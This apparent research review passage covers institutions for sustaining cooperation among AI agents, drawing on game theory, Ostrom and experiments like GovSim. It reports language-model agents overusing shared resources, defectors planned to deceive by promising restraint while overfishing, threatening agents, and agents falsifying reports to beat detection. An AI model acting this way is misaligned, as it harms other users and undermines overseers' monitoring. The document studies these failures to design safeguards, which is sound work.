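# Institutional design for sustaining cooperation in mixed populations of AI agents

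## What problem do institutions solve, and what makes a population mixed?

Institutional design for AI agents is the study of rules that keep a group of agents cooperating when each could gain by not cooperating. An AI agent here is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a multi-step task for a person or company with little supervision. The field draws on game theory, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries and irrigation systems, and experiments in which software agents play games for points.

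*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to one online service that can handle only so many at a time. Each assistant can send requests as fast as it likes or hold back. If too many rush, the service slows down for everybody. The assistants are anonymous to each other and cannot communicate to agree on a norm, and they act too quickly and too often for their users to approve each step. An assistant that rushes is serving its user well, so the problem can arise without any assistant being malicious or bad at its job.

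Real services have already come under this kind of strain. Willis and colleagues describe how crawlers collecting training data for language models accidentally took some small code-hosting sites offline. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage in May of its Wikidata Query Service, a public tool for searching its database of facts (Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May*, 2026). The foundation was "deeply concerned" about the effect of "rogue" agents on platforms like its own (Holt, *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, 2026). Public offices may face something similar. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) lists possible causes of such flooding, including that agents make an application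 easier to file and raise what the applicant can expect to gain from it.

### Two games and a lake

These are social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore gives an agent one more point whatever the other does. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. The only equilibrium here is for both to defect, even though both would get more by cooperating. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave six recent language models this game and three other social dilemmas to play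 once, and the models defected throughout, with or without extended reasoning.

The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. Each of *n* agents either contributes one unit to a common pot or keeps it; the pot grows by a factor *k*, and everyone receives an equal share, contributors or not. With *c* contributors, an agent earns

(*c* × *k*) / *n*, plus 1 if it defects.

With five agents and *k* = 2, each earns 2 if all contribute. If one free-rides, taking its share of the pot without contributing, it earns 2.6 and the other four earn 1.6 each. An agent gets back only 2/5 of each unit it contributes, so it always earns more by keeping the unit. The same holds whenever *k* lies between 1 and *n*. If three agents free-ride, the two remaining contributors earn 0.8 each, less than the 1 they would have had if nobody had contributed. The incentive to free-ride grows with group size.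 In a group of 256, the largest that Willis and colleagues simulated, an agent gets back less than a hundredth of what it contributes when *k* = 2.

Both games start afresh each time, but a common-pool resource, or commons, carries over. It is a shared stock that is hard to keep anyone from using and that shrinks with use, so how much is available later depends on how much agents take now. Suppose a lake holds 100 fish, and whatever remains after fishing doubles by the next month, up to a ceiling of 100. Five agents can take 10 each every month indefinitely, since they leave 50 fish, which grow back to 100. If one of them takes 30 instead, the total catch is 70, the remaining 30 fish double to 60, and the same catches in the second month empty the lake.

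The other four can save the lake only by cutting their own catch to 5 each while the stock is still at 100. Once it has dropped to 60, they must take nothing just to hold it there. They also do better by cutting back. If they carry on as before, and the agents split the last 60 fish in proportion to what each tries to take, each of the four ends up with fewer than 19 fish in total. At 5 a month, each has 20 by the fourth month. But their only means of protecting the lake rewards the defector, which takes six times as much as each of them for as long as the arrangement lasts.

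The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, argued that herdsmen will ruin a shared pasture because each gets nearly all the profit from adding a cow and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, answered with field cases in which fishers and farmers wrote their own rules, watched each other and punished offenders, often with good results. In one comparison, 18 of the 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well. Hardin later narrowed his claim to the "unmanaged commons", as Zhou and Ianchenko (2026) recount in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*. But Ostrom also found that "isolated, anonymous individuals overharvest", and that they do so less when they can talk to each other. AI assistants that share a service without knowing of each other are similarly isolated,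 and Hardin's prediction holds up under that condition.

### Changing what an agent gains, or what it can do

An institution is a set of rules, with some way of applying them, that changes what agents may do, what they know or what they gain. At the lake, a gate that lets each agent out with no more than 10 fish changes what the agents can do. A public list of everyone's catch changes what they know, and a fine for overfishing changes what they gain. These three correspond to choice rules, information rules and payoff rules, which are among the seven types in Ostrom's classification.

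The most important distinction for mixed groups of AI agents is between changing what agents gain from an action and limiting which actions they can take. Hardin drew a similar distinction between forbidding bank robbery and using parking meters, which make a long stay expensive and so give drivers "carefully biased options" instead of a prohibition. But a law against robbery also works mostly by threat of punishment, so a bank vault's door is a better example of limiting actions. Computer scientists who study norms for software agents separate the two more clearly. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) distinguishes "regimented" enforcement, which prevents agents from violating a norm, from "regulated" enforcement, which leaves violation possible but attaches consequences to it. In the shared online service, charging for each request is regulated enforcement,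 while having the server refuse the hundred-and-first request in a minute is regimented enforcement.

Sanctions "bite only insofar as agents value what the institution controls", according to *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026), a research agenda for agents that run heating and other building systems. Physical or technical limits do not depend on what agents value. For example, a check between an agent's decision and the machinery blocks a forbidden command whatever the agent wants.

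Much of the work on language-model agents focuses on incentives. Tewolde and colleagues compare four mechanisms: playing repeatedly with the same partner, seeing a partner's record, delegating to a mediator, and signing contracts with side payments. All four leave every original action open to the agents and are meant to make cooperation an equilibrium among players who care only about their own payoff. This approach is attractive because it does not depend on anyone's goodwill. Prompting or training models to be kinder helps only if users and developers choose to do it, and they stand to gain from agents that are less kind.

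Limits also have drawbacks. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on institutional rules for software agents, raises two: someone has to be able to build them, and they don't allow justified exceptions, such as a driver speeding in an emergency. A cap can stop an agent from taking 30 fish, but it can't make an idle agent contribute to a public good. A limit can do that only by collecting the contribution before the agent can withhold it. Some measures are both incentives and limits. The threat of closing an abusive account is an incentive, and the closure itself is a limit, though the agent may be able to get around it by opening another account.

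### Who is in the population

A mixed population is a group whose agents differ in model, instructions, owner or goals, so that some cooperate less readily than others. Different prompts to a single model can be enough to produce one. Willis and colleagues, for example, asked the same model for some strategies using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and for others using words such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested".

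A population can still be mixed after each agent is made more obedient to its user. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, stress that aligning agents with their respective owners cannot prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge. Their example is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. In this report, an agent is "less-aligned" if its aims or behaviour depart from the group's welfare, so this assistant is less-aligned even though its user may be delighted with it.

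Some failures in mixed groups come from the lack of a shared convention rather than from a social dilemma. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Both copies had the same goal, so they needed a common rule about which side to use, and a fine would have been a poor way to supply one.

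The most useful way to sort the members of a mixed population comes from distributed computing. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) describes a backup service in which computers with different owners store files for each other, and it allows for three types of machine. Altruistic machines follow the protocol even when doing so leaves them worse off. Rational machines depart from it if and only if they gain by it. Byzantine machines depart from it in any way, whether or not they benefit, because they are broken, misconfigured, hijacked, or pursuing some unknown goal such as harming the system. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) keeps the same three types and counts everything from simple faults to organised collusion as Byzantine.

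The types matter because a system can tolerate very different numbers of each. The protocol of Aiyer and colleagues tolerates any number of rational machines, since it makes following the rules worth their while, but its guarantees assume that at most (*n* − 2)/3 of the machines are Byzantine. In a dormitory of 500 students, one of its intended settings, all 500 machines could be rational, but the guarantees would not hold if 167 were Byzantine. A design that considers only selfishness may therefore fail because of one faulty machine. Treating all misbehaviour as a fault doesn't solve the problem, because the design then needs a limit on the number of faults, and nobody can promise one when every participant has a reason to cheat.

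AI agents call for a somewhat finer division, and the lake helps to draw it. Imagine again that one agent takes 30 fish.

A defector may have instructions to be selfish. This is the rational type, and it is the easiest to govern because a reliable fine of more than 20 fish makes the extra 20 not worth taking. It might even be deterred just by expecting the others not to reduce their catch. If they keep taking 10, the defector gets about 56 fish over two months and then none, whereas taking 10 a month would have brought it 60 by the sixth month. This deters only an agent that expects to still be fishing in six months.

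A machine may be loyal to a rival owner. If the owner simply wants fish, a fine that reaches the owner can still deter overfishing, which is why Aiyer and colleagues tie each machine to a real-world identity. But if the owner runs the fishery on the next lake and profits when this one is empty, the fine has to exceed a profit that the rule-makers cannot see, and they may lack the power to collect that much. If they can't collect it, only a cap on the catch protects the lake.

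A third possibility is that the agent is mistaken about the consequences. Even a small error can empty the lake. If one agent takes 11 fish instead of 10, once, and everyone then returns to 10, the stock at the start of each following month is 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36, and the lake is empty in the seventh month. Fining an agent that believes it is complying does little, unless the fine prompts its owner to repair it. Information works better, because if the group notices the error in the second month, it can restore the stock by catching two fewer fish in total that month. A cap also works, and doesn't depend on anyone noticing the error.

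A strategically deceptive agent weighs gains and losses, but it also tries to lower its chance of being caught. With a fine of 30 fish, an agent that takes 20 extra loses fish on average only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds. If it falsifies its reports until that chance is one-half, its expected fine is 15 fish and it gains 5 on average. Some misconduct is also hard to prove. In the backup service, a machine can fail to send a message, and a third party has no good way to tell whether the accuser or the accused is at fault. Incentives can therefore influence a deceptive agent only where monitoring can detect its misconduct, and a cap on the *reported* catch would not restrain it because it can falsify its reports.

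Last, the agent may be indifferent to penalties. It could be a program stuck in a loop, an agent on its final task, or one instructed to pursue a single goal and give no weight to credits or reputation. Raising the fine from 20 fish to 2,000 won't change its behavior, and only a limit on what it can do will keep it from emptying the lake. But an agent that is indifferent to losing credits may still be deterred by the threat of losing access to a tool that its task requires.

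Rule-makers will rarely know which of these agents they are dealing with, because the record shows the same 30 fish in every case. A modest fine can partly sort them, since an agent that keeps overfishing after paying it probably needs a cap. Agents that appear to have cut back are harder to classify, because the deceptive agent will be among them.

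## How much damage does an uncooperative minority do without institutions?

When nothing restrains it, one uncooperative agent among four or five is often enough to ruin a shared resource. The damage is hard to measure, though, because many groups of AI agents ruin the resource even without an uncooperative member.

### Collapse without a selfish member

The best-known test is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* to see whether language models can manage a commons. Its fishery is the lake from the earlier example, again with five agents but with fish measured in tons. Each month the agents, all copies of one model, privately choose their catches. The simulation then publishes every catch, and the agents discuss them in a group chat. A run ends after twelve months, or earlier if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other scenarios apply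 the same mathematics to shepherds sharing a pasture and factory owners polluting a river. Piatti and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own long-run income and avoided hinting that it should be greedy or cooperative. The agents could agree on limits in the chat, but only later versions of GovSim allow them to vote on rules or enforce them.

Piatti and colleagues ran 16 of the 2024 models five times in each of three scenarios. In 38 of the 48 model-scenario pairs, the resource didn't last the year in any run. Only GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived all five runs of a scenario, both in the fishery. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate (the share of runs in which the resource lasts to the end), with 8 runs out of 15. Many of the weaker models emptied the lake in the first month.

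Selfishness alone is a poor explanation for this. If the group empties the lake in the first month, each agent gets 20 tons on average, whereas if the group takes 50 tons a month, each gets 120 over the year. Selfish agents could still end up with 20 if each expected the others to grab first. But Piatti and colleagues also gave the models short reasoning problems, and the results suggest that models often fail to work out the sustainable catch unless asked to. Llama-3-70B, for example, calculated the sustainable catch in the fishery correctly 76% of the time when asked for it, but chose a sustainable amount only 4% of the time when asked simply how much it would catch.

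Piatti and colleagues raised average survival by four months by adding one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They based the sentence on a question from moral philosophy, "What if everybody does that?" Llama-3-70B went from surviving one month to surviving twelve in every run of the fishery and pollution scenarios, though it still failed in the first month of the pasture scenario. Because the sentence contains both the moral idea and the sustainable amount, the experiment can't show which of them caused the improvement. The sentence changed only the agents' information, not their payoffs or options.

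*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir et al., 2025) repeated the fishery tests with three runs per setting, and the models tested in both studies passed or failed as before. It also tested GPT-4o-mini, whose five agents emptied the lake in the first month, getting 20 tons each. With the extra sentence, they took exactly the sustainable maximum all year. Another variation replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up and agents must spend effort removing it. The mathematics was the same, so a purely self-interested model would have faced the same temptation in both settings. However, 8 of 11 models survived every run in the house, compared with 3 of 12 in the fishery.

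Some newer models do well in GovSim, even though recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), which ran GovSim with groups of four, both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini sustained the resource for all twelve rounds and never overused it.

The problem returns when the shared resource is harder to manage. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of one model a shared energy reserve to draw on at night. Each agent needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had a daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh, so the four together needed 11 kWh per round from the reserve. The reserve started half full, the level at which it regrew fastest. The agents could not communicate. Each had instructions to keep its own electricity service going throughout the run, and a warning that heavy use could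 reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone.

When the reserve could regrow by 11 kWh or more per round, all three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3) kept it healthy. When it could regrow by at most 9.17 kWh, they drained it in 29 of 30 runs. The reserve would have held steady if each agent had drawn only about half a kilowatt-hour less per round. More than nine-tenths of the resulting shortage came in the second half of the run, and it affected the same four agents that had caused it.

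Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated what purely self-interested players would do in the same setting. The result depends on the discount factor, the weight a player gives to each round relative to the one before. With a factor of 0.95, service ten rounds ahead counts about 60% as much as service now, and selfish players preserve the reserve. With a factor of 0.90, it counts about 35%, and they drain the reserve roughly as badly as the models did. Selfishness alone was therefore not enough to cause the collapse. The comparison is loose because the calculated players could follow only simple fixed policies, and because bad planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve regrows and failure to coordinate would all look the same as impatience in the results. Extra reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall by more than three-quarters but made no significant difference to GPT or Grok.

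These look mostly like failures of foresight, which need different remedies from failures of motive. Information or a cap can help, as with the mistaken agent at the lake. A fine probably has to come in the same month as the catch, because an agent that overlooks a loss of 100 tons over the year will also overlook a fine due at year's end. An agent that foresees the collapse and doesn't mind it will ignore the information, but a cap still limits its catch.

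### Adding one uncooperative agent

A minority can do damage through carelessness alone. Curvo and colleagues put GPT-4o-mini, which empties the lake on its own, in groups with DeepSeek-V3, which sustains it almost perfectly. With one GPT-4o-mini agent among five, the lake survived every run. With two, it survived one run in three, and with three or four it collapsed almost at once.

The first month accounts for much of this. If careful agents take 10 tons and careless ones take 20, a single careless agent leaves a stock of 80 for the second month, two leave 60, and four leave only 20. The agents couldn't talk until after the first harvest. The careful agents then proposed a limit, and the careless ones usually accepted it, but a careless majority had already left little to save. The outcome also depended on which model formed the majority. When Curvo and colleagues replaced the four DeepSeek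 agents with GPT-4-turbo, which also sustains the lake on its own, a single GPT-4o-mini agent ended every run in about four months.

Persuasion is less dependable against an agent that has different aims. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to make money, break rules if that helped, and not care whether any fish remained. The fishery survived in all five runs. In one of them, the newcomer took a large catch on arrival but cut back after discussion with the others, so even an agent with explicitly selfish instructions could be persuaded. In the other two scenarios, the resource collapsed in every run, usually within two months of the newcomer's arrival.

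Across all three scenarios, the newcomer reduced the survival rate from 53% to 33% and roughly halved the average amount each agent collected. The drop in survival would probably have been larger if GPT-4o had not already been failing most of its pasture and pollution runs. The four original agents also had an instruction to care about their village that the agents in the comparison runs lacked, so the test may understate the harm.

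Discussion generally helped less than these cases suggest. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for their four best models, the share of catches above the sustainable limit rose by just over 20 percentage points, but the resource lasted only about a month less on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect also varied widely. Without discussion, GPT-4o's survival time fell from 9.2 months to 2.4 in the pollution scenario, but it still lasted the full year in the fishery.

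Kulshreshtha and colleagues built defectors that were harder to persuade to cooperate. They made one agent in each group of four uncooperative and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write it a plan for every round and revise the plan during the conversation. The damage is clearest for GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the only two of the six models whose groups survived every run without a defector. With a defector, the GPT-5-mini groups survived 20% of runs and lasted six rounds on average. The GPT-4.1-mini groups survived none and lasted about five.

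Kulshreshtha and colleagues compared the plans' six kinds of conduct using GPT-4.1-mini in the fishery. The fishery collapsed fastest when the conduct was open greed or grabbing early so that the others had to accept what was left. One greedy plan was to take 25 tons every month. If the other three take 10 tons each, the total is 55, only 5 more than a full lake can replace, yet the lake is empty in the fourth month.

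Threats and panic buying did damage somewhat more slowly. A threatening agent demanded a large catch and promised to destroy the stock if anyone objected. A panic buyer grabbed fish because it feared that others were about to. It acted out of mistrust more than greed, so a cap that visibly bound everyone would remove its reason to grab. Deception, in which the agent promised restraint while planning to overfish, took longer still to deplete the lake.

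Punishment did the least harm, because the punishing agent cooperated until another agent broke a limit. But its penalty was crude. In one plan, it responded to a single violation by taking 40 tons in every remaining round, which hurt innocent agents as much as the offender. None of these groups had an institution, so the ranking measures how quickly each kind of conduct does damage, not how hard it would be to stop.

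### From one defector to a majority

Groups of four or five can't show what happens in a large population. Willis and colleagues simulated larger groups by having models write strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each received either a "collective" or a "selfish" instruction, described a strategy in words, and then turned it into a short program. This produced 512 programs for each combination of model, instruction and game. They mixed each model's "collective" and "selfish" programs in every proportion, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and drew 200 random groups for each mixture. Each game lasted 20 rounds. The programs' input included how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones, so they couldn't single out a defector.

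The first of the three games was the public goods game with a multiplier of 2. In the second, a collective risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1 extra point. In the third, a common-pool game, a cooperator takes half of an equal share of the stock, a defector takes a whole share, and the remainder regrows.

The rules of each game determine how many permanent defectors it can withstand. In the public goods game, each defector lowers the group's total payoff by the same amount, so there is no tipping point. The collective risk game can withstand defection by half the group. For the common-pool game, suppose that a fraction *c* of the group cooperates. Harvesting then leaves *c*/2 of the stock, which can at most triple before the next round. The stock therefore shrinks towards zero unless 3*c*/2 is greater than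 1, so more than two-thirds of the group must cooperate. A group of four can withstand one permanent defector, and a group of 64 can withstand 21.

Most of the programs responded to the other players or to the state of the stock rather than always cooperating or always defecting, so the measured results differ from these limits. Willis and colleagues report normalised welfare, which here runs from 0 for the lowest total payoff possible in a game to 1 for the highest. The figures below show how it changed as the selfish share of the group rose.

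| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collapses at about 60% selfish | High until about 60% selfish | High in fully collective groups of any size; selfish majorities do worse as groups grow |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Collapses at about 60% selfish, to nearly 0 | High until about 55% selfish | Same pattern as Claude |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Stays good even when all are selfish | High until about 50% selfish | Good at every mixture in groups of 4; only 0.5 in groups of 64 with no selfish members |

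The sudden collapse in the public goods game probably comes from the collective programs. Those written by Claude and GPT typically kept contributing as long as a fair minority of the others did, so they continued despite many free-riders and then stopped at around the same point. Gemini's collective programs typically contributed only if everyone else had. But its selfish programs were much more likely than the other models' to contribute in the first round, which seems to be why even its fully selfish groups did well.

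A selfish minority therefore does limited damage in many of these groups. In the collective risk game it can even help, because only half of the possible contributions are needed and any beyond that are wasted. Welfare in that game is highest when about half the programs are selfish.

Even when every agent was collective, Gemini's groups of 64 reached only half of the possible welfare in the common-pool game. The wording of the instruction also mattered. When Willis and colleagues used the word "collective" in the instruction for that game, all three models wrote programs that behaved more like the selfish ones than like those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial".

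### When users copy whoever earns more

So far the selfish share has been fixed, but real users can change their assistants. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and one of the two instructions. After every four games, each user compared earnings with another user chosen at random and either copied that user's setup or kept their own. The chance of copying was 50% if the two had earned the same amount, and it rose with the other user's lead, but only to 73% at the largest possible gap. A few users also switched at random. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the populations had settled as follows.

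| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 0.65 | 11% | 0.04 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 0.57 | 9% | 0.23 |
| Common pool | 56% | 0.91 | 19% | 0.15 |

In groups of 64, selfish users took over in all three games. Only 4% of choices in the public goods game were contributions, a share that equals normalised welfare in that game. Normalised welfare in the collective risk game was 0.23, slightly below the 0.24 that a group would score if nobody ever contributed. Such a group scores above 0 because the worst possible outcome is to fall one contribution short, which wastes all the others.

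Small groups partly rescued cooperation in the public goods and common-pool games. Willis and colleagues attribute this to chance differences between groups. If half of all users are collective, a collective user in a group of four is grouped with three others like itself in one game out of eight. In a group of 64, an all-collective group almost never happens. The programs in an all-collective group keep each other cooperating and earn more than most mixed groups, and other users then copy them. This depends on the programs responding to each other. An agent that always contributed would lose out even in groups of four, because it gets back only half of each unit it puts in.

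The same process doesn't work in the collective risk game, because a fully collective group has little advantage. In a group of four, two contributions are enough to reach the threshold. Each member earns 2 if all four contribute, but if only two do, those two still earn 2 and the others earn 3. Collective programs tended to contribute more than necessary, so a selfish user could join them, keep its unit and earn more without putting the benefit at risk. Welfare still stayed at 0.57, because small groups with a selfish majority reached the threshold more often than large ones.

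The welfare of 0.91 in the common-pool game is also weaker evidence for collective instructions than it appears. By the end, 84% of users had chosen Gemini, and nearly half of those had given it the selfish instruction. When Willis and colleagues made users respond more strongly to differences in earnings, the share giving the collective instruction fell to 12%, yet welfare rose to 0.94. Gemini's programs were restrained in small groups under either instruction, so users who copied the highest earners happened to spread restraint. In the public goods game, the same change lowered the collective share from 40% to 18% and welfare from 0.65 to 0.49.

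Willis and colleagues present these results as a sign of risk, not a forecast. The programs could not talk or be rewritten during a game, and the simulated users had no brand loyalty and could switch freely. Still, the public goods game gives a rough idea of how strong an incentive it would take to reverse the drift. In a group of four, an agent gains half a point per round by keeping its unit instead of contributing it, so contributing would be the better choice if keeping the unit always brought a fine of more than half a point. In a group of 64, the fine would have to exceed 0.97 points, nearly the whole value of the unit.

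## What does game theory say rules can achieve when some players will not cooperate?

Self-interested agents can keep each other cooperating without any outside authority if they expect to meet often enough, even when a few members of the group never cooperate. How many such members a group can tolerate depends mostly on what those members can do and whether the others can tell members apart.

### The threat of ending cooperation

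The folk theorem concerns games that the same players repeat. Tewolde and colleagues prove a simple version. If some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the one-off game, repetition can make that outcome an equilibrium too, provided the chance of another round is high enough. Their proof relies on the grim trigger strategy, in which a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever.

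The prisoner's dilemma shows how high the chance has to be. With the payoffs used earlier, two cooperators get 2 points each per round, two defectors get 1, and a lone defector gets 3. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ. Two agents that always cooperate each expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets 3 points, and then 1 point in every later round because its partner has stopped cooperating. It expects 3 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

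2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

An agent that defects gains one point now and loses one point in each later round, so it has no net gain if it expects at least one more round on average. The threat is also credible, because once one agent has set off the trigger, defecting is the best response to a partner that will defect forever.

The agents must not know when the game will end. If they do, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, points out that people often cooperate in such games anyway. He suggests this may be because an agent has to count the rounds to defect in the last one, and in a long game the gain may not be worth even a small effort. That effort probably does little to deter software agents from defecting,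 since the round number is already in their logs.

Under grim trigger, a single accidental defection also ends cooperation permanently. If each agent in a group of ten defects by accident in 1% of rounds, the first accident comes in about the tenth round on average. Shorter punishments can work if the agents are patient. When δ is 0.8 in the prisoner's dilemma, two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter defection, because the defector gains 1 point but then loses 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 points in expectation.

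### Groups with permanent defectors

The same reasoning shows how many constant defectors a group can have and still sustain cooperation. Suppose that in a public goods game with *n* = 10 agents and a multiplier of *k* = 2, *d* of the agents always defect, perhaps because they are broken or indifferent to penalties. The other agents know which ones these are, and contribute until one of them defects, after which nobody contributes again.

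While cooperation lasts, a contributor earns (*n* − *d*)*k*/*n* a round. By withholding its unit, it gains 1 − *k*/*n* once. From then on it earns 1 a round, so each later round costs it (*n* − *d*)*k*/*n* − 1. Contributing is at least as good when

δ ≥ (1 − *k*/*n*) / ((*n* − *d* − 1)*k*/*n*).

| Permanent defectors among ten | A contributor's earnings per round | Continuation probability required | Average length of a game at that probability |
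|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.44 | 1.8 rounds |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.57 | 2.3 rounds |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 5 rounds |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | Endless |

This is a worked illustration, not an experimental result, but it shows why cooperation can survive only a limited share of permanent defectors. With five permanent defectors, the five contributors earn 1 point each, the same as if nobody contributed, so the threat that the others will stop contributing gives them no reason to continue. In general, the threat works only if permanent defectors make up less than 1 − 1/*k* of the group, which is half when *k* = 2 and three-quarters when *k* = 4.

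In a small group, even one permanent defector can keep the others from sustaining cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues gave language models a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5. If all three players are rational, the formula requires a continuation probability of at least 0.5, and the experiment's value of 0.8 is well above that. A single permanent defector raises the requirement to 1, which 0.8 does not meet.

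The rule above exempts particular agents, so it requires knowing who they are. Anonymous members, such as the assistants that share an online service, can only agree to keep contributing as long as no more than *d* of them defect. This invites free-riding whenever fewer than *d* members are hopeless. Suppose a group of ten rational members tolerates two defectors. One member can stop contributing and earn 2.8 a round instead of 2, with no punishment. A second can then do the same and earn 2.6 instead of 1.8. A third defection would trigger punishment, so the group will tend to have two defectors.

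Exempting agents by name closes this gap but gives selfish agents a reason to pretend to be broken. Exempt agents would also become more common in a population where users copy whoever earns more, because with two of them in the group, each earns 2.6 a round while each contributor earns 1.6.

### Too many equilibria

The folk theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not that agents will reach it. Tewolde and colleagues note that defecting throughout remains an equilibrium under all the mechanisms they study. If everyone else will defect whatever happens, an agent gains nothing by cooperating alone.

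Unfair arrangements can also be equilibria. Suppose that fishing at the lake continues each month with probability 0.9, and that after any violation everyone grabs as many fish as possible, which empties the lake. Taking 10 fish each is an equilibrium, but so is one agent taking 18 every month while the other four take 8 each. An agent taking 8 a month expects 80 fish in total if it complies, but only 58 if it grabs everything the others leave in the first month, because there are no fish after that.

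Agents that meet only once, or that cannot talk, have no obvious way to settle on the same equilibrium. Designers often assume that they will anyway. Aiyer and colleagues, for instance, assume that rational machines will follow any protocol that is an equilibrium. This is fairly reasonable when one organisation distributes the software, because each agent can use the default settings to predict what the others will do. It is less reasonable when competing companies build the agents.

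### Rules for agents with private information

Mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules under which self-interested agents will produce it. The main difficulty is that the agents know things the rule-maker doesn't, such as how urgent their tasks are. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each agent does best by reporting such things truthfully.

Suppose a server has one free slot in the next minute, worth 10, 7 and 4 credits to three assistants. If the server allocates the slot by self-reported urgency, all three will exaggerate. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the value that the others lose because it takes part. Here the first assistant gets the slot and pays 7 credits, because the slot would otherwise have gone to the second assistant, which values it at 7.

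None of the assistants gains by lying. The winner's report determines whether it wins but not what it pays. It would still pay 7 if it reported 8, and if it reported 6 it would lose a slot worth 3 credits more than the price. The second assistant could win by reporting 11, but it would then pay 10 for something worth 7.

This protection covers only agents that act separately. If the second assistant agrees to report 0, the price falls to 4, and the two can split the 3 credits they save.

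False identities can do more damage when there are several slots. Suppose the server has two. Agent A needs both and values the pair at 10, while agent B would also use both but values the pair at only 6. If they report honestly, A wins and pays 6. Now suppose B registers under two names, each bidding 11 for a single slot, and both win. The mechanism charges each name the amount by which its presence reduces the reported value the other bidders get. With or without the first name, the others get at most 11, from giving the second name a slot, so the first name pays nothing. The same holds for the second name. B therefore gets both slots for free, even though A values them more.

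A faulty agent can also spoil the outcome without gaining by it. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) gives the example of a bidder that mistakenly bids more than anyone's true value. If the assistant that values the single slot at 4 bids 12, it wins and pays 10. Honest bidding is still the best choice for the other two, but the slot goes to the assistant that needs it least. Incentive compatibility still gives the sound agents reason to be honest, but it doesn't guarantee a good result when another agent malfunctions.

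Agents may also fail at a task after winning it. If one assistant can fetch some data at a cost of 2 but succeeds half the time, and another always succeeds at a cost of 3, the second is the better choice when the data are worth 10. A mechanism that compares only costs will choose the first. Porter's *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* requires agents to report their chance of failure as well. It presents mechanisms that make honesty the best choice in some of these settings and proves that none can exist in others.

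Prices have little effect on an agent that doesn't care about credits, but a fixed budget still limits how much it can take. Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025) describe a line of work on allocating one item per round without money. With *n* agents, each agent's benchmark is the value it would get from receiving the item in its favourite 1/*n* of the rounds. Repeated auctions with artificial credits let each agent secure 59% of that value however the others behave, as long as its values in different rounds are independent draws from the same distribution. With ten agents and 1,000 rounds, an agent could count on 59% of the value of its best 100 rounds. The credits act both as an incentive, since an agent that saves them can bid more later, and as a limit, since an agent with none left cannot bid. The limit fails if an agent can get a second budget by opening another account.

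### Equilibria that tolerate faulty agents

In an ordinary equilibrium, each agent's strategy is its best choice only if everyone else plays as expected. *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* (2014) states that "if there is one irrational person in the system, the equilibrium breaks down".

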